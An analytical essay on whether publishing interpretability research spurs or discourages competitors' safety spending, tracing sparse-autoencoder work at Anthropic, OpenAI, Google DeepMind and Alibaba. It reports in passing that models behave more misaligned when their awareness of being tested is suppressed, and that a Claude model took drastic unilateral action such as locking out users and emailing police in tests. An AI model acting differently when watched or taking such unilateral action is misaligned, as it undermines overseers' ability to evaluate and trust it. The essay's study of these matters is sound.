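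By November 2026 he wanted much stronger rules for testing in general. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his call for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, and for evaluators inside each company. These evaluators could come to expect companies to use published interpretability methods. For example, an evaluator who knew about Anthropic's Jacobian lens could ask OpenAI whether its latest model recognised its safety tests as tests, and how OpenAI knew.

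The effect on spending might be small even if the effect on safety were large. When the method and code are public, OpenAI might need only a few researchers for a few weeks to answer that question, so it would use interpretability more without doing much new research. Spending would rise further if evaluators asked for something that published tools can't yet provide, such as evidence that a model has no hidden aims.

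Companies can also satisfy a requirement without meeting its purpose. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game if they wanted to, and he says the same of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's frontier AI law separate from the safety policy it works by. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but thinks regulation is what changes those incentives. If he is right, publication raises competitors' spending mainly by giving regulators something specific to enforce, and achieves much less where there is no regulator.

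### Proof that a method works

Competitors may also invest more because a paper has made their own projects more likely to succeed. Suppose a project to find deceptive behaviour would cost a competitor $10 million and be worth $30 million if it succeeded. With a 25% chance of success, it would be worth $7.5 million on average, and the company wouldn't start it. If a paper from Anthropic raised the chance to 60%, the project would be worth $18 million on average, and the company would go ahead.

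Amodei's 2025 essay describes an experiment that could change a competitor's estimate in this way. One group at Anthropic gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. The experiment shows that the tools can contribute to a realistic investigation. A comparison with similar teams without the tools would be more persuasive.

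Disappointing results can instead lead competitors to invest less. If a competitor was paying for a $10 million project that it thought had a 40% chance of success, and a paper lowered that estimate to 10%, the project's expected value would fall from $12 million to $3 million and the company should cancel it. Publication would have lowered its spending without any free-riding. The company would have avoided a likely failure and could put the money into a better method.

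### The commercial threat

Amodei's 2025 essay bluntly argues that competitors who dislike Anthropic's planned commercial advantage should invest more themselves. This gives them a reason to spend that has nothing to do with looking responsible.

The competitive threat depends on Anthropic keeping something back. Suppose customers who need explanations would bring in $40 million a year in profit. If Anthropic keeps its method private, a competitor might spend $15 million developing its own and win half the business, for a net gain of $5 million. If Anthropic publishes the method and the tools, the competitor might win the same half after spending only $3 million to adapt them. That is more than it would spend if nobody had found a commercial use for interpretability, but $12 million less than if Anthropic had kept the method private.

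Amodei wants Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability and also to share its research. A few months after his essay, Fortune (2025) reported that he openly shares Anthropic's safety research, including its interpretability work. The two aims are compatible if Anthropic publishes what other developers need for safety and keeps private the software that turns it into a product for lenders. But the safety research and the commercial work may be hard to separate, because a method that explains a model's decision to a lender could also help researchers find out why the model lied.

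Anthropic could make competitors spend the most by publishing proof that a method works and withholding the method. Competitors would know the method was worth developing and would have to pay for nearly all of the work themselves. But the industry would pay several times for the same knowledge, and the least interested developers might not invest at all. A developer that cares about safety should prefer that a competitor get the method for $3 million rather than for $15 million a year later.

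### Matching only what others can see

Even when pressure works, a competitor may do only enough to relieve it. In the earlier example, developer B would spend 3 units on interpretability if nobody published, and nothing once A had published 6. Suppose outsiders now expect B to do s units of its own work. B's net cost of meeting that expectation is

s − 3 ln((6 + s)/6),

which is what it spends minus the value of what it learns. B will comply if failing to do so would cost it more than this in lost recruits, customers or goodwill.

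| Work outsiders expect of B | Net cost to B | Effect of publication on B's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | Falls from 3 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.78 | No change |
| 4 | 2.47 | Rises from 3 to 4 |
| 6 | 3.92 | Rises from 3 to 6 |

If outsiders expect 1 unit, the race to the top is working, because B does some research it would otherwise have left to A. But B spends two thirds less than if A had published nothing. For publication to raise B's spending overall, outsiders must expect more than 3 units, and B must stand to lose more than about 1.8 by falling short. Outsiders must also be able to tell 4 units from 1, which is difficult when they mostly see papers.

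Amodei's examples suggest that competitors copy cheap commitments more readily than expensive ones. He says other companies introduced their own versions of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which ties stronger precautions to more capable models, within a few months. When he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But Amodei told Calvin that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was still the only frontier company that refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, a policy that gives up revenue.

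The example of the evaluators also shows how a commitment can shrink after a competitor has matched it. In December, Mowshowitz wrote that the companies were doing good things by letting evaluators in but were not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Similarly, a company could set up an interpretability team that publishes regularly but never give it enough access or computing power to examine the company's best model.

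### Whether the example has to come from the frontier

Calvin's objections are mostly about what Anthropic does to stay at the front of the industry. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) identifies him as chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI and dates his criticism to 19 October, after the backlash against a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He criticised the computing deals and the weakened safety policy. He also complained that the bill would override significant parts of state law, that Anthropic had played down incidents in which its models hacked outsiders, and that it had said "you can't do safety from second place".

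Two days later, Amodei replied that many of these things follow from the race to the top, which he said works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei regards the computing deals and the use of Claude in research as ordinary business, and defends the changes to the safety policy as necessary flexibility. He agrees that Anthropic could have handled the bill, the hacking incidents and the comment about second place better.

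Calvin's list also suggests that a leading company can lower the industry's standards as well as raise them, a problem Amodei's reply leaves open. If OpenAI feels pressure to match Anthropic's interpretability team, it should feel some relief when it sees Anthropic drop a promise to slow down, because job candidates and legislators will then expect less of OpenAI too.

Mowshowitz thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to make several of the sacrifices Amodei lists. His main objection is that Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that the safety practices at the "top" are still far from adequate. He also argues that a company can lead on safety from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote in Part 2 that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and he admits in the main text that being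 ahead speeds up the whole field.

Staying ahead probably takes a large investment. WPXI reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which he called substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the gaps are that small, a company that fell to second place would be only a few months behind and would have much the same appeal to researchers and access to legislators.

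A lab's frontier status matters most for the commercial pressure it puts on rivals, because customers won't switch to a much weaker model just to get explanations. It also helps with recruitment, since many researchers want to work on the most capable systems. It matters much less for proving that a method works. Nanda used an open-weight model when he replicated some of Anthropic's findings with the Jacobian lens, and the method would have been just as useful to Google DeepMind if Claude had been in second place.

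## What competitors did after interpretability methods were published

Sparse autoencoders are the best test of the two predictions, because several developers worked on them around the same time and credited what they borrowed. After Anthropic published its first results in October 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ran large projects of their own, which is not what free-riding would lead us to expect. But both companies already employed interpretability researchers, and a group outside the large developers had published nearly the same method a month before Anthropic did.

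The last column of the table gives the prediction that each response would fit if nothing else had changed in the meantime.

| Date | What a developer published | What a competitor did next | Which prediction it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic's autoencoders for a one-layer model | Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on autoencoders | More spending |
| May 2024 | Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet | OpenAI published one for GPT-4 within weeks | Neither, since OpenAI must have started earlier |
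| June 2024 | OpenAI's training recipe | Google DeepMind used part of it in 2024, and Alibaba did so in 2026 | More spending on applying methods |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind's disappointing tests of autoencoders | OpenAI and Alibaba went on using them | Neither |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's open-source code for tracing circuits | Google DeepMind released tools for similar analysis in December | More spending on applying methods |
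| September 2025 | Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Google DeepMind treated it as a model for its own research | A change of subject, with no clear effect on spending |

### Who had the idea first

In 2022, Anthropic researchers published *Toy Models of Superposition*. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The researchers suggested either training models that have no superposition or searching a finished model for the combinations, a problem mathematicians call dictionary learning.

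Independent researchers soon tried dictionary learning with sparse autoencoders. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues posted an interim report in 2022, and Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues, including Sharkey, followed in September 2023 with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Cunningham's group compared its approach to a 2021 study that had already applied dictionary learning to a language model.

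*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which Anthropic published on 4 October 2023, describes the outside work as an independent response to Anthropic's 2022 paper, *Toy Models*. Anthropic's researchers tried several older dictionary learning methods before settling on an autoencoder similar to Sharkey's. *Toy Models* had therefore prompted research elsewhere, and Anthropic then benefited from that research.

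If Anthropic had kept its October paper private, OpenAI could still have started from Cunningham's, which already described the basic method. Anthropic's paper mostly added evidence about scale and advice on training. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, using 8 billion recorded activations, and found that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret. They also explained how to revive features that stop responding. These findings would have helped a company decide whether to fund a larger project.

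### OpenAI

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes autoencoders with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 appeared weeks later, in June 2024. Gao and colleagues had time to cite Anthropic's paper, but a project the size of OpenAI's takes months, so it could not have been a response. If anything from Anthropic prompted the project, it was more likely the one-layer paper from eight months earlier.

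OpenAI copied part of Anthropic's method and developed the rest itself. Gao and colleagues took their baseline design from Anthropic's 2023 paper, and one of their two ways of choosing an autoencoder's size from an update Anthropic posted in April 2024. They then changed the step that decides which features are active. Anthropic's design penalises activity in general, which keeps most features at zero but also shrinks the values of the rest. OpenAI's design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the others to zero, an idea from a 2013 paper. OpenAI's largest autoencoder had about 15 million working features, compared with roughly 12 million in Anthropic's largest, which was twice the size. OpenAI was therefore doing original research on a rival's method within months of adopting it.

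Gao and colleagues give technical reasons for the work, calling autoencoders promising but hard to train. They do not mention wanting to match Anthropic, though such a motive would be unlikely to appear in a research paper. OpenAI also had earlier experience with the idea through Gabriel Goh, who suggested TopK and whose 2016 article Gao and colleagues list among the technique's early uses. The project belonged to the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023, three months before Anthropic's first autoencoder paper. That paper therefore did not prompt OpenAI to form the team, though it may have changed what the team worked on.

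In May 2024, OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Their departure explains the timing better than free-riding does, although Anthropic published its most ambitious interpretability paper the same month. OpenAI's autoencoder work also continued. Gao and colleagues thank another manager for supporting them after the breakup, and Tom Dupré la Tour, one of the project's core researchers, was still using autoencoders at OpenAI in 2025 to study unwanted behaviour.

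OpenAI also pursued an approach that Anthropic had given up. Bricken and colleagues had spent a long time trying to train models whose neurons would be readable from the start, by allowing very few to be active at once. They use an example to explain why this failed. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron, and the text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which makes a different next word certain. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly after A but otherwise has to guess among three words, so its average error is 3/4 × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower error, so it produces a neuron with a mixed meaning even when there is no shortage of space.

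In November 2025, OpenAI published research on small language models with most of the connections between their neurons set to zero. Anthropic had instead limited how many neurons were active, and reported that this failed. That report may have saved OpenAI from repeating the experiment, or it may have made no difference, since OpenAI had its own reasons to want simpler circuits. Either way, OpenAI was funding a kind of interpretability research that Anthropic had stopped doing. This is consistent with the free-riding argument, because a competitor can only leave work to Anthropic if Anthropic is doing it.

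### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's researchers have explained more openly than other competitors why they took up autoencoders. Nanda, Smith and colleagues write that they hoped the method might give a readable description of any activation. They date the effort from *Towards Monosemanticity*, judge that they had learned little in the six months after it, and spent much of 2024 on it. Their account is the best evidence that an Anthropic paper changed what a competitor funded. They cite the method's promise as their reason, which fits the idea that publication makes a project less risky better than the idea that it creates pressure to look responsible.

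Google DeepMind already had an interpretability team when Anthropic's paper came out. Its researchers had published a study of circuits in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, in July 2023. Anthropic's paper gave them a new method to try. They also adopted the format of Anthropic's monthly research updates, publishing small results and failed experiments that did not merit a paper.

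Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, both used the method and changed it. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed the shrinking problem by having one part of the network decide whether a feature is active and another estimate how strongly. A later version, JumpReLU, sets a feature to zero when it falls below a learned threshold. The team chose JumpReLU for its first public suite, Gemma Scope, because it performed slightly better than the alternatives. OpenAI's researchers had compared several designs and concluded that TopK was best overall. Both competitors were therefore paying to improve the published method and each other's versions of it.

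Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July, together with Mishax, a tool its researchers had built for their own interpretability work. Lieberum and colleagues explain that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their large autoencoders on private models, which made the autoencoders harder for outsiders to build on. Google DeepMind thus spent more partly because the two companies had not released those models.

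The best evidence on the other side is Google DeepMind's decision in 2025 to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether autoencoders could help detect users with harmful intentions. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on about 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. An ordinary probe that used all the activations was almost perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit its training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

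The researchers did find one benefit. They learned from the features that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, and that a detector could have used these differences to tell the prompts apart. They also knew of disappointing results from several outside groups, and said that their own results alone would not have been enough to change their plans.

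Google DeepMind's team published its failures with autoencoders and suggested that the whole field had probably invested too much in them. A company that wanted to free-ride on Anthropic's autoencoder research would instead have had every reason to encourage Anthropic to continue. The 2024 paper on gated autoencoders and the 2025 announcement each list eight authors, seven of whom appear on both, which suggests that the team changed subject rather than shrank. Author counts are only a rough guide to spending, because a company can cut a team's computing budget without losing anyone.

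On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a larger set of tools that covers more models than the first suite. The team made the new suite's chat versions using the kind of further training it had recommended after its failed tests. The company had reduced its research on improving autoencoders but continued to pay for autoencoders that others could use.

Part of the new suite follows Anthropic's research more closely. In May 2025 Anthropic released open-source code for circuit tracing, which produces a diagram of how features influence one another as a model arrives at an answer. The method relies on transcoders, which are related to autoencoders but learn to imitate one of a model's components instead of reconstructing its activations. Google DeepMind included transcoders for every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models and recommended them for this kind of analysis. For the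 two smallest sizes it also trained cross-layer transcoders, the design Anthropic had used for its circuit diagrams. However, the first Gemma Scope, released months before Anthropic's code, already included a set of ordinary transcoders based on outside research from 2024. Anthropic's release is therefore a much better explanation for the cross-layer transcoders than for the others.

The most recent case of influence, Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, involved little money. Suppressing that awareness raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to roughly 8%. The researchers suppressed it with a steering vector derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. Nanda, Smith and colleagues use the case to argue that researchers should try the simplest methods first and measure them on concrete tasks.

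Google DeepMind's team says it now chooses problems by comparative advantage and favours areas of safety that it thinks others neglect. This is a form of substitution. If Anthropic covers a topic well, the team has more reason to work on something else. A team that behaves this way will do less of whatever its competitors publish most, but its total spending need not fall.

### Alibaba's Qwen team

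The clearest example of a competitor using published recipes on its own models is the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, which in spring 2026 released autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. According to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the team kept the 50 or 100 strongest features for each piece of text, as in OpenAI's TopK, and used OpenAI's technique for training dead features, citing Gao and colleagues. It took a way of filtering out extreme activations from another outside paper. Almost none of its features were dead by the end of training.

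Alibaba still had to pay for the training, and it used data from the models' original training that no other company has. Without the recipes, the team might have spent more on trial and error, or might not have started.

The team's motives seem to have little to do with safety. The team argues that researchers have mostly used autoencoders to inspect models after the fact and should use them to improve models instead. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the features active during the answer, found one associated with Chinese text, and suppressed it. The model then kept to English. They later applied the same idea in training to make the fault rarer. They also used features to find near-duplicate questions in benchmarks, to classify toxic text in several languages, and to produce examples of endless repetition so that training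 could discourage it. Alibaba Cloud said interpretability could be "one of the core engines driving model evolution".

Alibaba's investment fits the prediction of higher spending, but it is not what Amodei hopes a race to the top will produce. Alibaba seems to have invested because the method helps it build better models. Some of the work, such as the toxicity classifier, is relevant to safety, but a company can use autoencoders to fix stray Chinese words without finding out whether its model has hidden aims.

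That difference may also explain why the disappointing results did not deter Alibaba. Shortly before Alibaba's release, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known in advance. Missing the other 91% would be a serious failure for a developer trying to rule out deception, but a developer fixing a known fault needs only the feature that causes it.

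### Researchers who changed companies

Researchers also carry knowledge between developers when they change jobs, as several who worked on autoencoder papers have done. Hoagy Cunningham was first author on the independent 2023 paper and, eight months later, a co-author of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet paper. Callum McDougall, another co-author of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, was working at Google DeepMind by the time it reduced its autoencoder research in 2025. Jeff Wu managed the core researchers on OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoders, and by September 2025 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed him as an Anthropic employee. Nanda worked on interpretability at Anthropic before he led the work at Google DeepMind, and Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI.

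The companies' researchers also talk to one another. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI thank Trenton Bricken of Anthropic for commenting on a draft before publication, and list Chris Olah, Adly Templeton and several Google DeepMind researchers among the people they discussed the work with.

This means publication itself had a smaller effect than the timeline suggests. If Anthropic had kept its method secret, some of it would probably have reached OpenAI and Google DeepMind anyway through new employees and conversations, although non-compete terms and confidentiality agreements might have slowed its spread. Those conversations also depend partly on publication, because researchers can discuss their work freely only if their employers intend to make it public.

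Staff moves can also look like free-riding. OpenAI's GPT-4 project had four core researchers, so it lost a quarter of them when Wu left. If OpenAI's interpretability work had then shrunk, an outsider might have concluded that the company was relying on Anthropic's papers, when it had lost a researcher to Anthropic. The total number of researchers in the field would have stayed the same. A move in the other direction could equally be mistaken for evidence that publication encourages rivals to invest. When McDougall went to Google DeepMind, its capacity for interpretability research grew, but the total number of people doing such research did not.

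### Rising budgets and a shared enthusiasm

Spending on all kinds of AI research rose quickly between 2023 and 2026, so before-and-after comparisons are especially weak here. If a company's interpretability budget rose from $10 million to $14 million while its total research budget rose from $1 billion to $3 billion, it would probably publish more interpretability papers, even though interpretability's share of its research spending had fallen from 1% to less than 0.5%.

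A better comparison would be between a competitor's staff growth in interpretability and its growth in another area of safety research where Anthropic publishes little. If staff grew by 60% in interpretability and 50% in the other area, publication could plausibly account for the extra 10 percentage points, and general growth for the rest. This would still overstate the effect of publication if new capabilities had made interpretability more urgent. Developers do not publish the staffing figures needed for this comparison.

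OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba all paid to train autoencoders after Anthropic had published its method. This sequence can rule out the extreme result from the simple public-good model, in which competitors stop paying for research once one developer pays enough. It can't rule out the milder result, in which they paid for some research but would have paid for more if Anthropic had not published. Publication may also have had little effect on total spending and a larger effect on what the money was spent on.

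That effect on direction could itself be a problem. In the earlier example, three teams trying different methods had a combined chance of about 66% of finding a reliable test for hidden aims. If an exciting paper leads all three to work on the same method, and it either works for all of them or fails for all of them, the combined chance is only 30%. That is the same as if two of the teams had stopped working, even though no one would be free-riding and spending might be higher.

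Published successes may have led companies to concentrate on autoencoders in 2024. Google DeepMind's researchers later concluded that they had progressed more slowly than they could have because they measured how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations rather than whether they help with real tasks. OpenAI was competing with them on the same measure. But some of this work was necessary, since nobody could have known whether autoencoders would work on the largest models without trying. By the end of 2025 the companies' research had become more varied, partly because failures had been published too. Google DeepMind was working on concrete safety problems and OpenAI on models with fewer connections.

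### Meta, xAI and other quiet developers

A developer that publishes almost no interpretability research is more likely to be free-riding than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI are the obvious examples, since neither has a publication record in this field comparable to those of the three most active companies.

Meta has benefited from other people's interpretability work because it released the weights of its Llama models, which let outsiders build tools for them. Anthropic's circuit-tracing code, for example, worked on a small Llama model when the code was released. Meta could therefore learn about its own models, at least those with published weights, without paying for the research. In October 2025, Meta researchers also published a method that uses transcoders and circuit diagrams like Anthropic's to detect mistakes in a Llama model's reasoning, which suggests that at least some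 of its staff can apply what competitors release.

xAI has published so little that its use of outside tools is a matter of guesswork. Its silence is some evidence that it does not have an interpretability team, but how much depends on how likely it would be to publish if it had one. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% belief that a company has a team, and thinks that a company with a team would publish something in a given year 60% of the time. After a silent year, the probability that the company has a team falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If the company is secretive and would publish only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. An interpretability team that spends its time checking models before release might have good reasons to publish nothing.

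A company without an interpretability team is not necessarily a free-rider either, because it might have spent nothing even if Anthropic had not published its research. Its managers might think interpretability is a waste of money, or be in too much of a hurry to do any safety research. An outside evaluator with access to a quiet developer's staff could tell free-riding from these other explanations by asking whether anyone runs published interpretability tools on its models before release, and whether the company ever considered paying for its own research and decided that Anthropic's was enough.

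## Why developers publish or withhold interpretability research

Free-riding hurts the company that publishes only if a rival uses the knowledge, or the money it has saved, to win that company's customers. The simple public-good model leaves out this competition, so developer A does equally well whether or not B and C copy it. The model of two competing firms includes it, and in that model a firm that publishes everything while its competitor publishes nothing does much less research.

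The firms in that model cannot keep their results secret, though secrecy is often a better response to free-riding than cutting research. Suppose a $10 million project would be worth $14 million to Anthropic in its own work. Publishing the results would bring $3 million in recruits and goodwill, but it would also let competitors take $5 million of Anthropic's business. Anthropic would gain $4 million by keeping the results private and $2 million by publishing them. If the lost business rose to $8 million, publishing would lead to a $1 million loss, while secrecy would still bring a $4 million gain. Anthropic would then cancel the project only if it couldn't keep the results secret, for example because its researchers would leave if they couldn't publish. A developer that loses business to free-riders is therefore likely to stop publishing before it stops doing research.

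### Companies whose rivals use their science

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, find that companies do more research when they use it themselves and less when their rivals use it. They study research, which companies often publish, rather than product development, which companies can patent. American businesses spent $337 billion on research and development in 2018, but only a fifth of that went to research, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*.

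Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020, working-paper version) studied 3,807 publicly traded American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015, matching about 800,000 of their scientific papers to the patents that cited them. They counted citations from a company's own patents as internal use, and weighted citations from other companies' patents by how much the two companies' sales overlapped, so direct competitors counted most. Companies with cited papers received an average of 8.6 outside citations a year, but only 3.1 after this weighting, which suggests that much outside use does the publisher little harm. As a check, they compared the citations with an earlier survey of laboratory directors and found that companies whose patents cited more corporate science also tended to rate other firms' findings as more important to their projects.

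The economists followed each company over time, controlling for its research spending and patents. A company later published about 0.7% more papers when citations from its own patents were 10% higher, and about 0.7% fewer when citations from rivals were 10% higher. Its stock market value also rose with citations from its own patents and fell with citations from rivals.

These figures probably understate the harm from rivals. A promising discovery attracts both a company and its rivals, so the company's research and its rivals' citations can rise together even if those citations discourage the research. To account for this, Arora and colleagues used changes in tax credits, which made rivals' research cheaper or more expensive for reasons unrelated to scientific opportunity. The estimated fall in papers then doubled to about 1.4%. Even so, about two extra citations from a company's own patents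 offset three from rivals. Arora and colleagues do not claim to prove that rivals' use of a company's research causes the fall.

The study measures research by counting papers, so it also cannot show whether companies did less research or published less of it. Some separate evidence suggests that companies cut research. Its share of American companies' spending on research and development fell from over 31% in 1985 to about 20% in 2008, and DuPont closed its central laboratory in 2016.

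It is less clear how much of the long decline in corporate papers comes from rivals' use of the research. Arora and colleagues estimate that changes in citations could explain up to 40% of the decline. They get this figure by multiplying their estimates by very large percentage changes, including a 350% rise in rivals' tendency to cite corporate science. If each further rise in citations has the same proportional effect, papers would have fallen by only about 13%, compared with an actual fall of about 60% relative to sales.

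The finding applies to interpretability only when competitors use the research to improve their products. If OpenAI uses an Anthropic method to look for hidden aims in its own models, it takes no customers from Anthropic. But when Alibaba used OpenAI's training recipe to build tools that stopped a Qwen model from slipping into Chinese, it improved a competing product. As interpretability becomes more useful for fixing ordinary faults, developers will have more reason both to keep it private and to fund it. In the study, internal use encouraged companies to do more research, especially when their valuable patents drew on their recent papers. For the same reason, Anthropic's turn towards work with nearer-term uses could make its interpretability team's budget more secure.

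### What the publisher gets back

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a competitor's model causes a disaster that costs Anthropic $5 billion in lost customers and new restrictions. If a published method reduced the chance to 1.9%, it would save Anthropic $5 million a year on average, probably far more than it costs to write a paper. Anthropic would get this benefit even if the competitor copied the method and spent nothing on its own research, but not if the competitor built a large interpretability team and never checked the models it sold.

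Publication also brings corrections and improvements, such as the outside work on sparse autoencoders that Anthropic later drew on. Nanda replicated some of the Jacobian lens results, which showed Anthropic that those results did not depend on something peculiar to Claude. Outside checking matters more when a company uses a tool to decide whether a model is safe to release, because a flaw that outsiders had no chance to catch might lead the company to release a dangerous model.

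Publishing research also helps companies hire. Arora and colleagues point out that if companies did research mainly to impress customers, regulators and talented researchers, citations from rivals should make a company more valuable. They found the opposite on average. Interpretability could be an exception, because Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to recruit and potential buyers cannot easily judge a chatbot's safety.

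Publishing a paper may also help competitors less than a cautious executive fears. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) examines how companies respond to science from universities and other public institutions. Companies responded little or not at all to abstract advances. People trained at universities increased companies' innovation, while university inventions replaced some of the companies' own. By analogy, a competitor would gain more from Anthropic's code or a former Anthropic employee than from a paper alone. But the analogy is loose, because a rival developer's paper is usually much closer to what a company needs than a university's is.

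### What publication costs

The simplest reason not to publish is the time it takes. Researchers who spend a month preparing a paper could have spent it on the next experiment, and many results are too small or messy to justify that. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* and similar posts from Google DeepMind take less time to write because they can be informal.

Publishing honest findings can also bring bad publicity. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 reported that the model sometimes took drastic action, such as locking a user out of systems or emailing the press and the police, in tests where the user was involved in serious wrongdoing and the model had access to a computer and was told to take initiative. Anthropic described this as concerning, but some people thought the company wanted the model to behave this way, and some news coverage vilified Claude. A competitor whose model behaved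 the same way would avoid those headlines if it published nothing.

Competitive worries can limit sharing even when everyone agrees that it would improve safety, as the self-driving car industry shows. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people, each from a different organisation in the industry, about records of crashes and near-crashes. All of them saw benefits in sharing, and one complained that test cars from many companies drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over. But companies rarely share more than the law requires, and the official American crash reports contain little detail.

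The interviewees worried more about revealing how their companies work than about privacy or cost. Companies already blur people's faces and have ways to handle large amounts of data. But a competitor could learn from the records which situations a company considers dangerous, how it designed its sensors and machine learning systems, and where its cars still fail. Some records could also expose the company or its drivers to legal claims. Finding the important moments in large amounts of driving data takes skilled work, so the interviewees saw the selected data as their companies' property. One called data "the new gold", and another observed that every company thinks it has a unique advantage.

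The study is small, and the researchers found interviewees through their own professional contacts. Most interviewees were engineers and researchers, who may not know why executives refuse to share safety knowledge. But the study shows that a company can withhold this knowledge even when its staff recognise the benefits of sharing it.

A study of an AI developer's own best model could reveal where the model fails and something about how the company trained it. A general method reveals much less. Sandhaus and colleagues similarly suggest that car companies could share dangerous road scenarios on a common simulator without exposing the systems that handle them. They also note that Volvo let other manufacturers use its engineer Nils Bohlin's seat belt patent. Volvo gave away a finished design that competitors could use without seeing the rest of its engineering, as Anthropic does when it publishes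 a lens.

AI developers probably gain less from keeping interpretability research secret than car companies gain from keeping safety research secret. People buying a car care whether it crashes, and governments may keep it off the road until the company shows that it is safe, but few people choose a chatbot because it is less likely to have hidden aims.

### The case that developers hoard safety research

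Some AI safety researchers worry that developers already practise "safety hoarding", withholding important safety research for commercial reasons. A developer might keep a technique private so that it can advertise the safest model. It might support a safety rule that only its technique can satisfy, so that competitors have to stop selling until they catch up. It might save a striking result until greater public worry about AI would draw more attention to it. Meanwhile, researchers elsewhere would repeat the work, and competitors would release more capable models without the technique.

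Some of these motives are more plausible than others. Saving a result for later is risky because another team might publish it first, and a developer that wants a reputation for safety would do better to start building that reputation now. The advertising motive also depends on whether customers would pay for the kind of safety on offer. A bank would pay for a model that doesn't use the bank's computers for its own tasks. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is slightly less likely to cause a worldwide catastrophe, since the bank would bear only a tiny share of the harm. Developers therefore have the strongest commercial reason to withhold techniques that address both kinds of risk, and a method for detecting when a model is pursuing its own aims could be one.

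People who argue that AI developers hoard safety research are confident that some of it stays internal, but much less sure why. They accept that lack of time and the small size of many results probably explain most of the withholding. Their evidence about particular companies comes largely from current and former employees, many of them anonymous.

| Developer | What staff have described |
|---|---|
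| OpenAI | Much safety work goes unpublished, and policy researchers need more approvals than they used to |
| Google DeepMind | Researchers need to persuade several colleagues, and some papers must wait six months |
| Anthropic | Researchers are generally free to publish, but teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort |

Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, made the comment about unpublished work at OpenAI when he wrote about the company in July 2025. A former OpenAI policy researcher also found it harder to publish work that raised a problem without a solution. But a former member of OpenAI's technical staff recalled that the Superalignment team, which produced the GPT-4 autoencoder, had mostly been free to publish. An Anthropic employee said the company's policy was to publish safety research, though not all of it, even when publishing hurt the company commercially. People who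 still work for a company have reasons to praise it, and a few conversations can't show how often it turns a paper down.

An outsider could test the argument that developers hoard research by counting how often managers refuse to publish results that a team could post in an afternoon. Lack of time would be a poor explanation for those refusals. The number of refusals would be more useful than the number of papers, and a developer could give it to an evaluator without revealing the research.

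### Google DeepMind's embargo

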